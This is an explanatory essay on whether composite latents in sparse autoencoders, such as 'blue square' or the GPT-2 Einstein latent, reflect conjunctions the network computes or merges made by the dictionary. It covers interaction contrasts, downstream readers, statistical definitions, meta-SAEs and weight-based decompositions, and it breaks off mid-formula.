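# Composite latents in sparse autoencoders: dictionary artifacts or conjunctions the model computes

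## How a sparse autoencoder comes to merge two features into one latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to take a vector of numbers from inside a larger network and rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because many dictionary entries match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Some entries match a combination, such as "blue square". The larger network may compute that combination and use it as a unit, or it may keep "blue" and "square" separate, in which case only the SAE has merged them.

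### Activations, directions and superposition

Most SAE research concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector per token. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a non-linear function to each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that earlier layers write to and later layers read from. An activation is the vector of values at one such point in the network for one token.

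A long-standing hypothesis gives activations a simple internal structure. Each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions for whatever features are present. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where vᵢ is a vector of length one for feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on most inputs. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, a later component can recover aᵢ, at least approximately, by taking the inner product of x and vᵢ.

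The number of features m can exceed the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition and produced it in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, using directions that were not all at right angles. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. If large networks do the same, their single neurons will often respond to several unrelated things, and anyone looking for features will have to search for directions instead of neurons.

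### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE performs that search. For an activation x, its encoder computes a list of non-negative numbers f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero. E and D are matrices and c and b are constant vectors, and training adjusts all four. Each entry of f belongs to one latent. Latent i is active when fᵢ is above zero, and it then adds fᵢ times the i-th column of D to the reconstruction. That column is the latent's decoder direction. Training minimises, over a very large number of activations,

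loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for fewer and weaker active latents. Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the values of f smaller and the directions longer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss in a more general form that allows other penalties. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f.

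*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. One latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The neuron that tracked this latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

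### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, each blue or red and a square or a circle. It represents colour and shape separately, so the activation for a blue square is v(blue) + v(square), and the vectors for the four properties are perpendicular and of length one. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly with either of two dictionaries. The first has a latent for each property, so a blue square activates two latents, "blue" and "square". The second has a latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent, whose decoder direction points along v(blue) + v(square).

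Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower for the dictionary of combinations, which needs one active latent instead of two. The sum in the loss above is then √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2. A composite latent is a latent that is active only when two or more separately describable properties occur together, and those properties are its parts.

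Nothing in the network has to correspond to the combination for this to happen. The encoder has a non-linear step of its own, and that step is enough to detect it. The expression

ReLU(v(blue)·x + v(square)·x − 1)

equals 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle, a red square or a red circle. So the SAE itself can compute "blue AND square" from an activation in which the two properties merely sit side by side.

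Leask and colleagues use a version with three colours and three shapes, where the combinations need nine latents and the parts need only six. A small dictionary may have too few latents for all nine combinations, so they expect composites mainly in larger SAEs. (They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".) *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same pressure for a colour and a shape that often co-occur. Frequent co-occurrence isn't necessary. In the example above, the composite dictionary has the lower loss even when colour and shape are independent.

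This argument concerns the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, some of them nested. The ten settings varied the degree of nesting, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size. Earlier theory shows that the optimum of the exact objective merges two nested features, but none of the 200 SAEs merged any, and none recovered the full set of true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly using directions that typically lay far from every true feature (a median best cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means the same direction), and their codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. The sparsity penalty is a reason to suspect that a composite latent is a dictionary artifact, but it is not enough to establish where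 the latent came from.

### Combinations that a network may need

A composite latent can also be a correct finding, because a sum of parts cannot express some things. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum of vectors as a capybara perched on a duck. Similarly, a picture of a blue square and a red circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a red square and a blue circle. If a single activation has to describe the whole picture, adding the four colour and shape vectors gives the same result for both. A network that must tell the pictures apart needs more than this sum, and a separate vector for each combination of colour and shape would be enough.

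Olah (2023) describes another benefit in *Distributed Representations*, using examples of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. If a network has one unit for each pair of colour and shape, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do this. A black circle and a white triangle together contain one black, one white, one circle and one triangle, and so do a black triangle and a white circle. The neuron's responses to each pair therefore add up to the same total whatever the weights, so it cannot respond strongly to both shapes in the first pair and weakly to both in the second.

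Many combinations in language look like candidates for a single latent. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), which adds products of latents to the SAE decoder, gives the example of "Starbucks", whose meaning is not the meaning of "star" plus the meaning of "coffee". An ordinary SAE decoder can only add, so it can either use a separate latent for "Starbucks" or activate "star" and "coffee" together. In the second case, the reconstruction looks just like that of a passage that happens to mention a star and some coffee, so the dedicated latent seems to be the better description. But the meaning of a name is a fact about English, which makes a dedicated vector inside the network plausible without showing that there is one.

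The SAE's sparsity penalty and the transformer's own computation may both contribute to composite latents in a trained model. Bricken and colleagues found, to their surprise, hundreds of latents for the word "the", each tied to a context, such as "the" in physics or "the" in mathematics. One explanation is that the transformer represents the word and the topic separately, and the sparsity penalty pushes the SAE to combine them. The other is that the transformer itself has a direction for the pair because this helps it predict the next word. With separate representations, its next-word scores would add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words that occur in physics. A direction for the pair could favour physics nouns more sharply than that sum allows. Bricken and colleagues thought the second explanation was probably true to some extent, but that a better dictionary method might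 still find a more compositional set of features in the same transformer.

### Why activating examples do not decide

Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting inputs that activate it, often those that activate it most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. Some do this by hand and others have a language model write the description. For the blue-square latent, the inputs would be blue squares, and the description would be accurate.

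The description "fires on blue squares" would be equally accurate for latents from two quite different networks. In the first network, the activation for a blue square is v(blue) + v(square). In the second, it is v(blue) + v(square) + w, where the network adds the vector w only when both properties are present. An SAE for the first network can isolate blue squares with the threshold shown earlier. An SAE for the second can do the same, or it can pick up w directly. Both latents fire on the same inputs, so both produce the same list of examples. A longer list, or near misses such as blue circles and red squares, would show more exactly when the latent is active, but not whether the conjunction comes from the network or the SAE.

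Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE learns only from activations, so its latents could in theory reflect "structure in the training data alone", with no relevance to the network's function. They therefore also measured how their latents affected the transformer's output.

The usual tool for finding the parts of a composite latent is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A probe can find "red" in the activations even if the network doesn't store colour separately. Olah describes a network with one unit for each colour-shape pair and no unit for red. A probe for "red" still succeeds there, because it can add up the units for all the red pairs.

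### What depends on the answer

A merged latent does limited harm when an SAE is used only to describe what an activation contains, because "blue square" is a true description of an activation that contains blue and square. It matters more when researchers use latents to explain how a network reaches its output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLPs compute, and then draws a graph of the steps from prompt to output, called a circuit. If a path in the graph passes through a "blue square" latent, the graph implies that the network forms the conjunction and that later steps depend on it.

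In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a small case in which a transcoder learned a latent for a combination that the original network doesn't compute. The network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one independently. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it and made one input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros everywhere else, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent for that whole input, although the original network has no unit for the combination. The transcoder's latents for the three separate positions shifted so that they stayed inactive on the repeated input. The effect required both the repetition and the pressure towards sparsity. This was a preliminary experiment on a toy network, but the correct answer is known, unlike in studies of language models.

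*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure, also in a toy model with a known mechanism. The network computed a logical function in several successive steps, and the transcoder could replace them with a sum of single-step circuits that matched the network's behaviour. In both cases, the outputs on familiar data give little sign that the mechanism is different. Olah notes that a different mechanism may generalise differently to inputs unlike those in training.

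For a latent such as "blue square", one has to find out whether the network computes and uses the conjunction or the SAE has merged two features that the network handles separately. Suppose a circuit shows "blue square" driving some output, and someone changes the square from blue to red. If the network relies on the conjunction, the contribution that the circuit assigns to that latent should disappear. If it handles colour and shape separately, the part of the contribution that came from "square" will remain.

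## What it means for a conjunction to belong to the model

Whether "blue square" is a feature of the network or only of the SAE depends on what the activation contains when both properties are present and on how the rest of the network uses that activation. These two factors can vary independently.

### The interaction component

Let A be "blue" and B be "square". The number xA is 1 for a blue input and 0 for any other colour, and xB is 1 for a square and 0 for any other shape. Suppose the activation at some layer is

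h = xA·a + xB·b + γ·xA·xB·c

where a, b and c are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and γ is a number. The product xA·xB is 1 only for blue squares, so the last term vanishes for everything else. The vector γc is the interaction component: it is present only when A and B occur together, and it comes on top of their own vectors. If γ is zero, the activation is an additive code, meaning that a blue square gets the vector for blue plus the vector for square and nothing extra.

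Four activations are enough to recover the interaction component. Take the value with both parts, subtract the value with A only and the value with B only, and add the value with neither. The result is the interaction contrast:

(a + b + γc) − a − b + 0 = γc

The vectors for blue and square cancel. Anything that is the same in all four inputs, such as a constant offset or a vector for the picture's background, also cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice.

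The same recipe works for a single number, such as a neuron's activity or the score of a possible next word. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) extend the recipe to any number of features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They add up the values for every subset of the features, with a minus sign for each subset that is missing an odd number of features. For "large blue square" this takes eight values, and the result is the part that depends on having all three properties together. The contrast for a pair can depend on what else is active, so Ma and colleagues average it over many backgrounds.

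In real activations, unlike in h, the interaction component need not be perpendicular to a and b. For example, a network might represent blue a little more strongly in squares than in circles. The contrast would then point along a, and the network would have no separate direction for "blue square", only some extra blue. A non-zero contrast shows that the code isn't additive, but one also has to check its direction.

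### Three readers

A reader is a later neuron, attention head or output that takes its input from a particular direction of the activation. Its weights determine which direction. Three simple readers of h behave quite differently:

R1 = ReLU(a·h) + ReLU(b·h)

R2 = ReLU(a·h + b·h − 1)

R3 = ReLU(c·h)

Their values for the four kinds of input, with γ zero or positive, are:

| Reader | Neither | Blue only | Square only | Blue square | Contrast |
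|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | γ | γ |

R1 amounts to one neuron for blue and another for square, with their outputs added, so its response to a blue square is the sum of its responses to each property alone. R2 is zero unless both properties are present. It takes no input from c, so its contrast is 1 even when γ is zero. R3 responds only to the interaction component, not to blue or square themselves.

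The formula for R2 is the same one that let an SAE detect blue squares in an additive code, but here the threshold is part of the network, not of the SAE attached to it.

A reader can therefore respond to a conjunction because of its own threshold, because of the activation, or, often, because of both. For example, the reader ReLU(a·h + b·h + c·h − 1) has a contrast of 1 + γ, where the 1 comes from its threshold and the γ from the activation.

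Ma and colleagues prove a result that isolates the threshold's contribution. They construct activations by keeping or removing the contributions of chosen SAE latents, then run the rest of the model. If the rest of the model computes a weighted sum plus a constant, the latents' effects on the output add. The constructed activations are additive by design, so any interaction in the output must come from a later non-linear step. They measured some interaction in all 57 of their settings, though much of it was small. This inference fails with natural inputs, because even a linear reader such as c·h has a contrast of γ.

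### Four outcomes for a composite latent

Suppose an SAE for this layer has a "blue square" latent. Putting the activation and its readers together gives four cases:

| Activation | Readers | What the latent is |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Separate readers for blue and square (R1) | A dictionary artifact |
| γ = 0 | A reader that needs both (R2) | Parts that a later reader combines |
| γ > 0 | A reader of c (R3) | A genuine conjunctive feature |
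| γ > 0 | No reader of c | A by-product |

The clear cases are the dictionary artifact (R1) and the genuine feature (R3). In R1, only the SAE merges the two properties, and nothing the network does depends on their conjunction. In R3, an earlier step computes the conjunction, the activation carries it in its own direction, and a later component uses that direction.

A network needs no extra resources to produce small interaction components as by-products. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(xA + xB − 0.5) might serve as a rough detector for "blue or square". It outputs 0 when neither feature is active, 0.5 when one is, and 1.5 when both are, so its contrast is 0.5. What it writes to the residual stream therefore depends slightly on the combination, even if nothing later uses that dependence. A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a similar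 effect. A neuron that helps compute both A and B will be closer to saturation when B is active, so the network's representation of A will depend somewhat on B.

The post concerns XOR, which is true when exactly one of two properties is present. XOR is a useful test case because no weighted sum of an additive code can produce it: every such sum has a contrast of zero, and XOR has a contrast of −2. When γ is above zero, a·h + b·h − (2/γ)·c·h equals XOR on all four inputs. A linear probe that detects XOR is therefore evidence of an interaction component, but a probe that detects "blue AND square" is not, because an additive code and a threshold are enough for that. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* considers the possibility that models represent such combinations "by accident", as a side effect of other useful computation. Without some such explanation, it would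 be hard to see how a network could have the capacity to represent them, since the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

R2 is the awkward case, because the latent's decoder direction points along a + b and R2 takes its input from exactly that direction. Since the network uses the direction, it would be unfair to dismiss the latent as an artifact. But the network hasn't computed a conjunction yet. Before R2 applies its threshold, its input along a + b is 0, 1, 1 or 2, which is a count of the parts present and has zero contrast. The latent is active only for blue squares, which matches R2's value after the threshold, so the SAE in effect computes the conjunction one step before the network does.

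The latent correctly predicts which inputs will trigger R2, but someone who uses it to explain how the network works will put the AND in the wrong place and may overlook the neuron that performs it. Calling such a latent a genuine conjunctive feature would also make the term too broad, because any sum of directions would qualify once a later neuron applied a threshold to it. It seems better to treat this as a separate case, in which the direction belongs to the network but a later neuron computes the conjunction.

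Many downstream components read a real activation, so the cases can also coexist. One neuron may respond to anything blue while another responds only to blue squares.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

An SAE is trained only on h. Suppose two networks have the same activations, with γ = 0, but one continues with R1 and the other with R2. The same training run on either network gives the same SAE, with the same "blue square" latent. In one network the latent is an artifact, and in the other it matches a direction that a neuron reads. A larger dataset or a better SAE would not distinguish the two cases, because the networks differ only in their later weights. With the right inputs, the activations at one layer can show whether γ is zero, but not how later layers use those activations.

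The word "feature" can mean two things here. Features of the activations are the directions that best describe the activations' statistics, for instance with the fewest bits, while features of the model are the directions the network uses in its computation. One way to make the second meaning precise is to draw the whole network as a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another. The features of the model are then the ones that make this graph simplest.

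The structure in a model's activations can differ from the structure the model uses, even where no composite is involved. Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, and every pair of numbers in the data happens to lie on one complicated curve. The network makes no use of the curve, but anyone who studies its activations will find it. Or suppose a layer of ten neurons approximates x², so that a weighted sum of the ten gives the answer. The output depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional space. SAE training doesn't favor that direction, because it doesn't use the output weights, where the direction is easy to find.

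Changing the sparsity penalty is unlikely to stop an SAE from merging colour and shape into one latent when the network uses them separately. One could build an SAE that favours separate latents for colour and shape, but that would assume in advance that the network uses them separately.

Sparsity can also lead an SAE to learn parts when the network uses conjunctions. Suppose an activation contains three properties from each of two groups. A dictionary with a latent for each cross-group pair needs nine active latents to represent it, while a dictionary of parts needs only six. A well-tuned SAE should then learn the parts, but the network may still use the pairs, perhaps because they suit a later computation.

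Finding product structure in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. For two colours and two shapes, the four activations a + b, a + b′, a′ + b and a′ + b′ form a rectangle, which a careful researcher could notice without looking at any later layers. But the same rectangle is compatible with both R1 and R2.

### Statistical definitions

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to get further with statistics alone. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a list of M. If every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, no other dictionary can describe the same activations equally well. Any other exact dictionary must use more active features on some inputs, and if it also has fewer than M features, it must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

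The idea has been explained with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save this person effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take something like "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better for anyone who has to describe both situations.

This theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because they aren't varied enough. Each input has exactly one colour and one shape, always at the same strength. If blue could be twice as strong while square stayed the same, the activation would be 2a + b, which a latent pointing along a + b could not reconstruct alone. Sparse autoencoders should therefore be most likely to learn composite latents where two properties nearly always occur together in fixed proportions. Peng and colleagues expect the same, and call such mixtures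 "molecules".

The theorem is a good answer to the charge that an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that later parts of the network use the features. The theory requires that some function can recover the features from the activation, and the network need not contain that function.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical criterion for when a feature with several dimensions is really one feature. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are either independent of each other or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, and the different breeds of a dog never occur together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

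Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets them. The separability index is the least information that one group of coordinates gives about the other, over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the feature's values that fall close to zero along some direction. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. In GPT-2, the days of the week lie on a circle, and this feature has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48. Among 1,000 clusters of SAE latents, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combines the two indices.

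A pair can fail this standard and meet a functional one, or the reverse. If colour and shape are independent in the data, the pair is reducible, even in a network where R2 responds only to blue squares. The pair may count as irreducible if the strengths of colour and shape depend on each other in a way that no rotation removes, even if the network reads each separately. An interaction component would make a pair harder to split, but so would an ordinary correlation in the training text.

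Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and separately tested whether models use the circles. They gave prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of 49 correctly. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 correctly. Its circle of days may serve some other purpose, but it clearly didn't enable the model to count days.

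### Readers that need different dictionaries

There may be no single answer to which dictionary is the network's. For example, a language model might have directions for 1,000 animals, all inside a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, where the dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. An elephant is then a particular setting of the 50 attributes. Some circuits might read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others might read "furry", because furry animals are a problem for people with allergies. The circuits that read "size" might use the same direction for houses and economies.

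Each of these 1,050 features has a direction that a circuit can read. But the activation for an elephant equals both the "elephant" vector and the sum of the 50 attribute vectors, each scaled to its value for an elephant, so adding the animal and attribute vectors together gives twice the activation. A dictionary can contain both sets at half strength, but its values then differ from those the circuits receive. A circuit that reads "elephant" would appear to take half of its input from the elephant latent and half from the 50 attributes.

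If a dictionary contains only animals or only attributes, half of the circuits look simple and the other half look very complicated. In a dictionary of animals, the circuit that reads "size" has a thousand small connections, one for each animal. In a dictionary of attributes, a circuit that links cats in space to rainbows needs 50 connections just to recognise the cat.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that activations contain features as a sum of directions from the claim that a linear reader can recover each feature. People often treat these as one hypothesis. In the animal model, a linear reader can recover all 1,050 features, but no sum of all of them gives the activation.

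In the terms used above, "elephant" is a composite latent with 50 parts and no interaction component, similar to the case of R2. An elephant gives a value of 1 along the elephant direction, while an unrelated animal typically gives about 0.14 (1/√50), positive or negative, so a reader with a threshold can tell them apart. The attributes also have their own readers. A composite and its parts can both belong to the same model at the same layer, so it is more useful to ask which readers use each direction than to ask which latent is real.

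### Objections

Some researchers reject this description of the animal model and regard the attributes as its true base units. If an animal is only its attributes, then an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes have identical activations, and nothing in the model represents "elephant" regardless of what it looks like. Each animal is then a combination of attributes that can vary freely, as "blue square" is, and a good dictionary should leave it out.

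This seems right as a description of what the activation stores, but the circuits that read the elephant direction still exist, and they remain hard to recognise in a graph of attributes. The network's neurons are base units in a similar sense, since every direction is a combination of them, yet few people would accept a list of neurons as an explanation. If each animal also had a random component of its own, alongside its attributes, it would have an identity apart from its looks, and the two dictionaries would probably still conflict.

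A stronger version of the objection involves further training. Suppose a model learns how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. In the attribute model, this may add a new attribute. Newer circuits would then read the old combination plus the new attribute, while older circuits would still read only the old combination. In a model with a separate "elephant" component, both kinds of circuit would share that component. This is a fair warning against giving two directions the same name. But an ordinary elephant direction can also drift during training, leaving older and newer circuits with slightly different versions of it. A careful tool would report two related features in either kind of model.

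Interpretability needs more than an accurate translation of the network's activations. On one view, the network uses neither vocabulary, because "red" and "square" are human words, and the job of interpretability is to translate. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so on this view they should account for the same effects as "red" (whether attributions come out the same is a separate matter). But neuron values also meet this standard. They describe an activation perfectly, which an SAE never does, and they account for every effect on the output. If any accurate translation were good enough, there would be no need for an SAE. People want one because they hope to find a vocabulary in which the network's steps are simple, and whether a vocabulary does this depends on what the readers do. It doesn't depend on human names, since R1 and R2 would differ in the same way if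 nobody had a word for blue.

A more modest position is that a readable translation is worth having even if its structure is wrong. Knowing that a network represents red things and squares in some form is much better than having no idea what it represents. The wrong structure becomes a problem when someone relies on the translation to predict new behaviour. Imagine a network that draws animals. Its first 30 layers interpret the request and pass on 50 attributes, and the next 30 layers draw whatever the attributes specify. Given suitable attribute values, it would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. An SAE on the later layers might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network can draw only the animals that have latents.

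This example may overstate the danger for language models, which do many different things but only a few at a time. An SAE for such a model has to spread its latents over all of these tasks. It may not have room for a thousand animal latents, and could do better with 50 attribute latents that are often active together. That would be welcome, but it would result from the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, so we would learn little from it about the readers.

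### Starting from the weights

If whether a conjunction belongs to the model depends on the parts of the model that read it, one could look for those parts first and infer the features afterwards. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that each input needs as few of them as possible to produce its output. One component could read "elephant" and another "size" without double counting, because the components must sum to the weights, not to the activation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes weights and activations together in order to describe each weight component by the information it reads or writes.

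These methods are still young. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial parameter decomposition ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 components in use, whether the run started with half or four times the usual number. This is encouraging because it suggests that the level of detail is not just a setting the researcher chooses. But a researcher should also be able to remove any combination of the components that an input doesn't need, and the trained decomposition only partly meets that requirement.

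## Splitting the decoder vector into simpler directions

If "blue square" is only a merger of "blue" and "square", its decoder direction should be close to a sum of their directions. Anyone who has the SAE's weights can check this without running the network. Take the latent's decoder direction d and a list of candidate directions u₁ to uₘ, all of length one, and look for a few candidates whose weighted sum comes as close to d as possible:

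minimise ‖d − (β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₘuₘ)‖²

Every βⱼ must be zero or positive, and at most k may be positive. The remainder r is d minus the best sum. Since d has length one, ‖r‖² is the share of d that the candidates don't explain. In an additive code, d = (a + b)/√2, so the fit gives "blue" and "square" a coefficient of 0.71 each, and r is zero.

The limit k matters because a long enough list of directions can fit any vector. In a space of 768 dimensions, 768 independent directions are enough if the coefficients may be negative. Trying every set of k candidates takes too long, so researchers usually add candidates one at a time or penalise the sum of the coefficients, as an SAE does.

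Coefficients can't be negative because a latent can only add its direction. This restriction has a cost. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) identifies it as one reason why SAE decompositions of steering vectors (vectors that researchers add to an activation to change a model's behaviour) can mislead, since some of the negative coefficients are meaningful. The same thing can happen with a decoder direction. Suppose an SAE has a "square" latent that is active on every square, as well as a "blue square" latent. It can reconstruct a blue square in any of these ways:

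b + a

0.5b + (a + 0.5b)

1.5b + (a − 0.5b)

The first term comes from the "square" latent and the second from "blue square". The last line is an example of an identity that Peng and colleagues use in their theory. Whenever one latent is active on all of another's inputs, the SAE can subtract some of the first latent's direction from the second's and make the first latent more active to compensate, without changing when either is active. The middle line shows the opposite shift, which works only if the first latent's activity stays above zero. The regression gives a different answer each time. It finds no square in the first version of "blue square" and half as much square as blue in the second. In the third it can't use −0.5b, so it returns "blue" and an unexplained remainder of 20%, although the activation contains only the two parts.

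### An SAE trained on another SAE

The candidates can be other latents of the same SAE, latents of a smaller SAE, or directions learned for the purpose. Leask and colleagues learned the directions with the second SAE mentioned earlier, which they call a meta-SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a language model whose activations have 768 entries. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and uses about four of them on average for each decoder direction. After 2,000 passes through the data, it explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

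A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then described each meta-latent from the SAE latents that use it. For each of 1,000 random SAE latents, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of its meta-latents and had to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents clearly have recognisable meanings, but this is a lenient test of composition. The four wrong options were random latents, so "science" and "German" might be enough to identify an Einstein latent, though they would do little to distinguish it from a Heisenberg latent. The correct latent had also contributed to the descriptions of its own meta-latents.

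A better sign is that the meta-latents resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the fit became only slightly worse. The replacement directions were learned from GPT-2's activations, so they had not been fitted to the decoder directions they were now used to reconstruct.

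### What the Einstein latent contains

The best-known example is a latent for references to Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick (Bussmann, Pearce and Leask) first described meta-SAEs in a 2024 post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, which gives the coefficients. It also lists the latents closest to Einstein in the same SAE and in one with 3,072 latents:

| Meta-latents (coefficient) | Nearest in the same SAE (cosine) | Nearest in the smaller SAE (cosine) |
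|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists (0.31) | "Physics" (0.50) | Economics, maths or physics (0.39) |
| Prominent figures (0.30) | Famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) | Science and scientists (0.39) |
| Space and astronomy (0.25) | "Astronomer" (0.47) | Prominent figures (0.37) |
| German names and words (0.21) | Edison (0.47) | Germany and Germans (0.31) |
| Electricity and energy (0.20) | Famous writers and philosophers (0.45) | Astronomical terms (0.30) |
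| Words starting with a capital E (0.19) | "Scientist" (0.43) | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29) |

The last two columns are plain similarities, which count overlapping content more than once. "Physics" and "scientist" both score highly partly because they resemble each other, and a regression would divide the shared content between them. The middle column also shows why a latent's neighbours in its own SAE make poor candidates. The Edison latent is similar to the Einstein latent but isn't a component of it.

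The capital E is the most informative entry, because it is hard to see why a network would compute a conjunction of physics, fame and a first letter. Combining them can, however, make an SAE's code sparser. The word "Einstein" always begins with E, so if the Einstein latent also supplies the spelling, a separate latent for words starting with E can stay inactive. Spelling also appears in a "rugby" latent, whose parts include sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

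Other entries are harder to read as parts. The latent for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Companies that make such software are often based in those cities, but the cities are not part of what defines Android. A direction's label can also be a poor guide to what it does. Bart and colleagues edited GPT-2's "Tokyo" latent by swapping some of its meta-latents for those of "Paris". Adding one for features of Romance languages made French and the euro the most likely answers for Tokyo's language and currency, as one might expect. But a meta-latent for words containing "us" could make the model place Tokyo in France, which the researchers say they could not explain satisfactorily.

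### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one to another, a method they call stitching. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. If this is below a threshold, the latent counts as novel, and adding it to the smaller SAE tends to improve the reconstruction. If it is above the threshold, the smaller SAE already represents much the same information. The latent then has to replace its counterparts, because adding it would count that information twice. The threshold was 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for two SAEs of Gemma 2 2B.

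One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it, and that SAE reconstructs text containing "make sure" noticeably worse than other text. So smaller SAEs lack some information, and a candidate list taken from one may lack a component that the composite needs. Other latents closely matched several latents of the smaller SAE, as expected of composites.

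A cosine threshold of 0.7 is not a good test of whether a composite latent is novel. A "blue square" latent has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each of its parts, so it only just avoids being counted as novel. "Large blue square" has a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of its three parts, and would count as novel even if it contained nothing new. The Einstein latent's best match in the 3,072-latent SAE has a cosine of 0.39, so it also counts as novel, but the meta-SAE splits it into directions similar to those in that SAE.

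### What a good fit can hide

Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic, in the sense that they decompose into simpler ones. It is tempting to go a step further and call these latents dictionary artifacts. But take the formula for h, in which a blue square has the activation a + b + γc, and suppose that one latent reconstructs all of it. The squared length of its direction, before scaling, is 2 + γ². Only γc lies outside the parts, so the share that "blue" and "square" can't explain is

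γ²/(2 + γ²)

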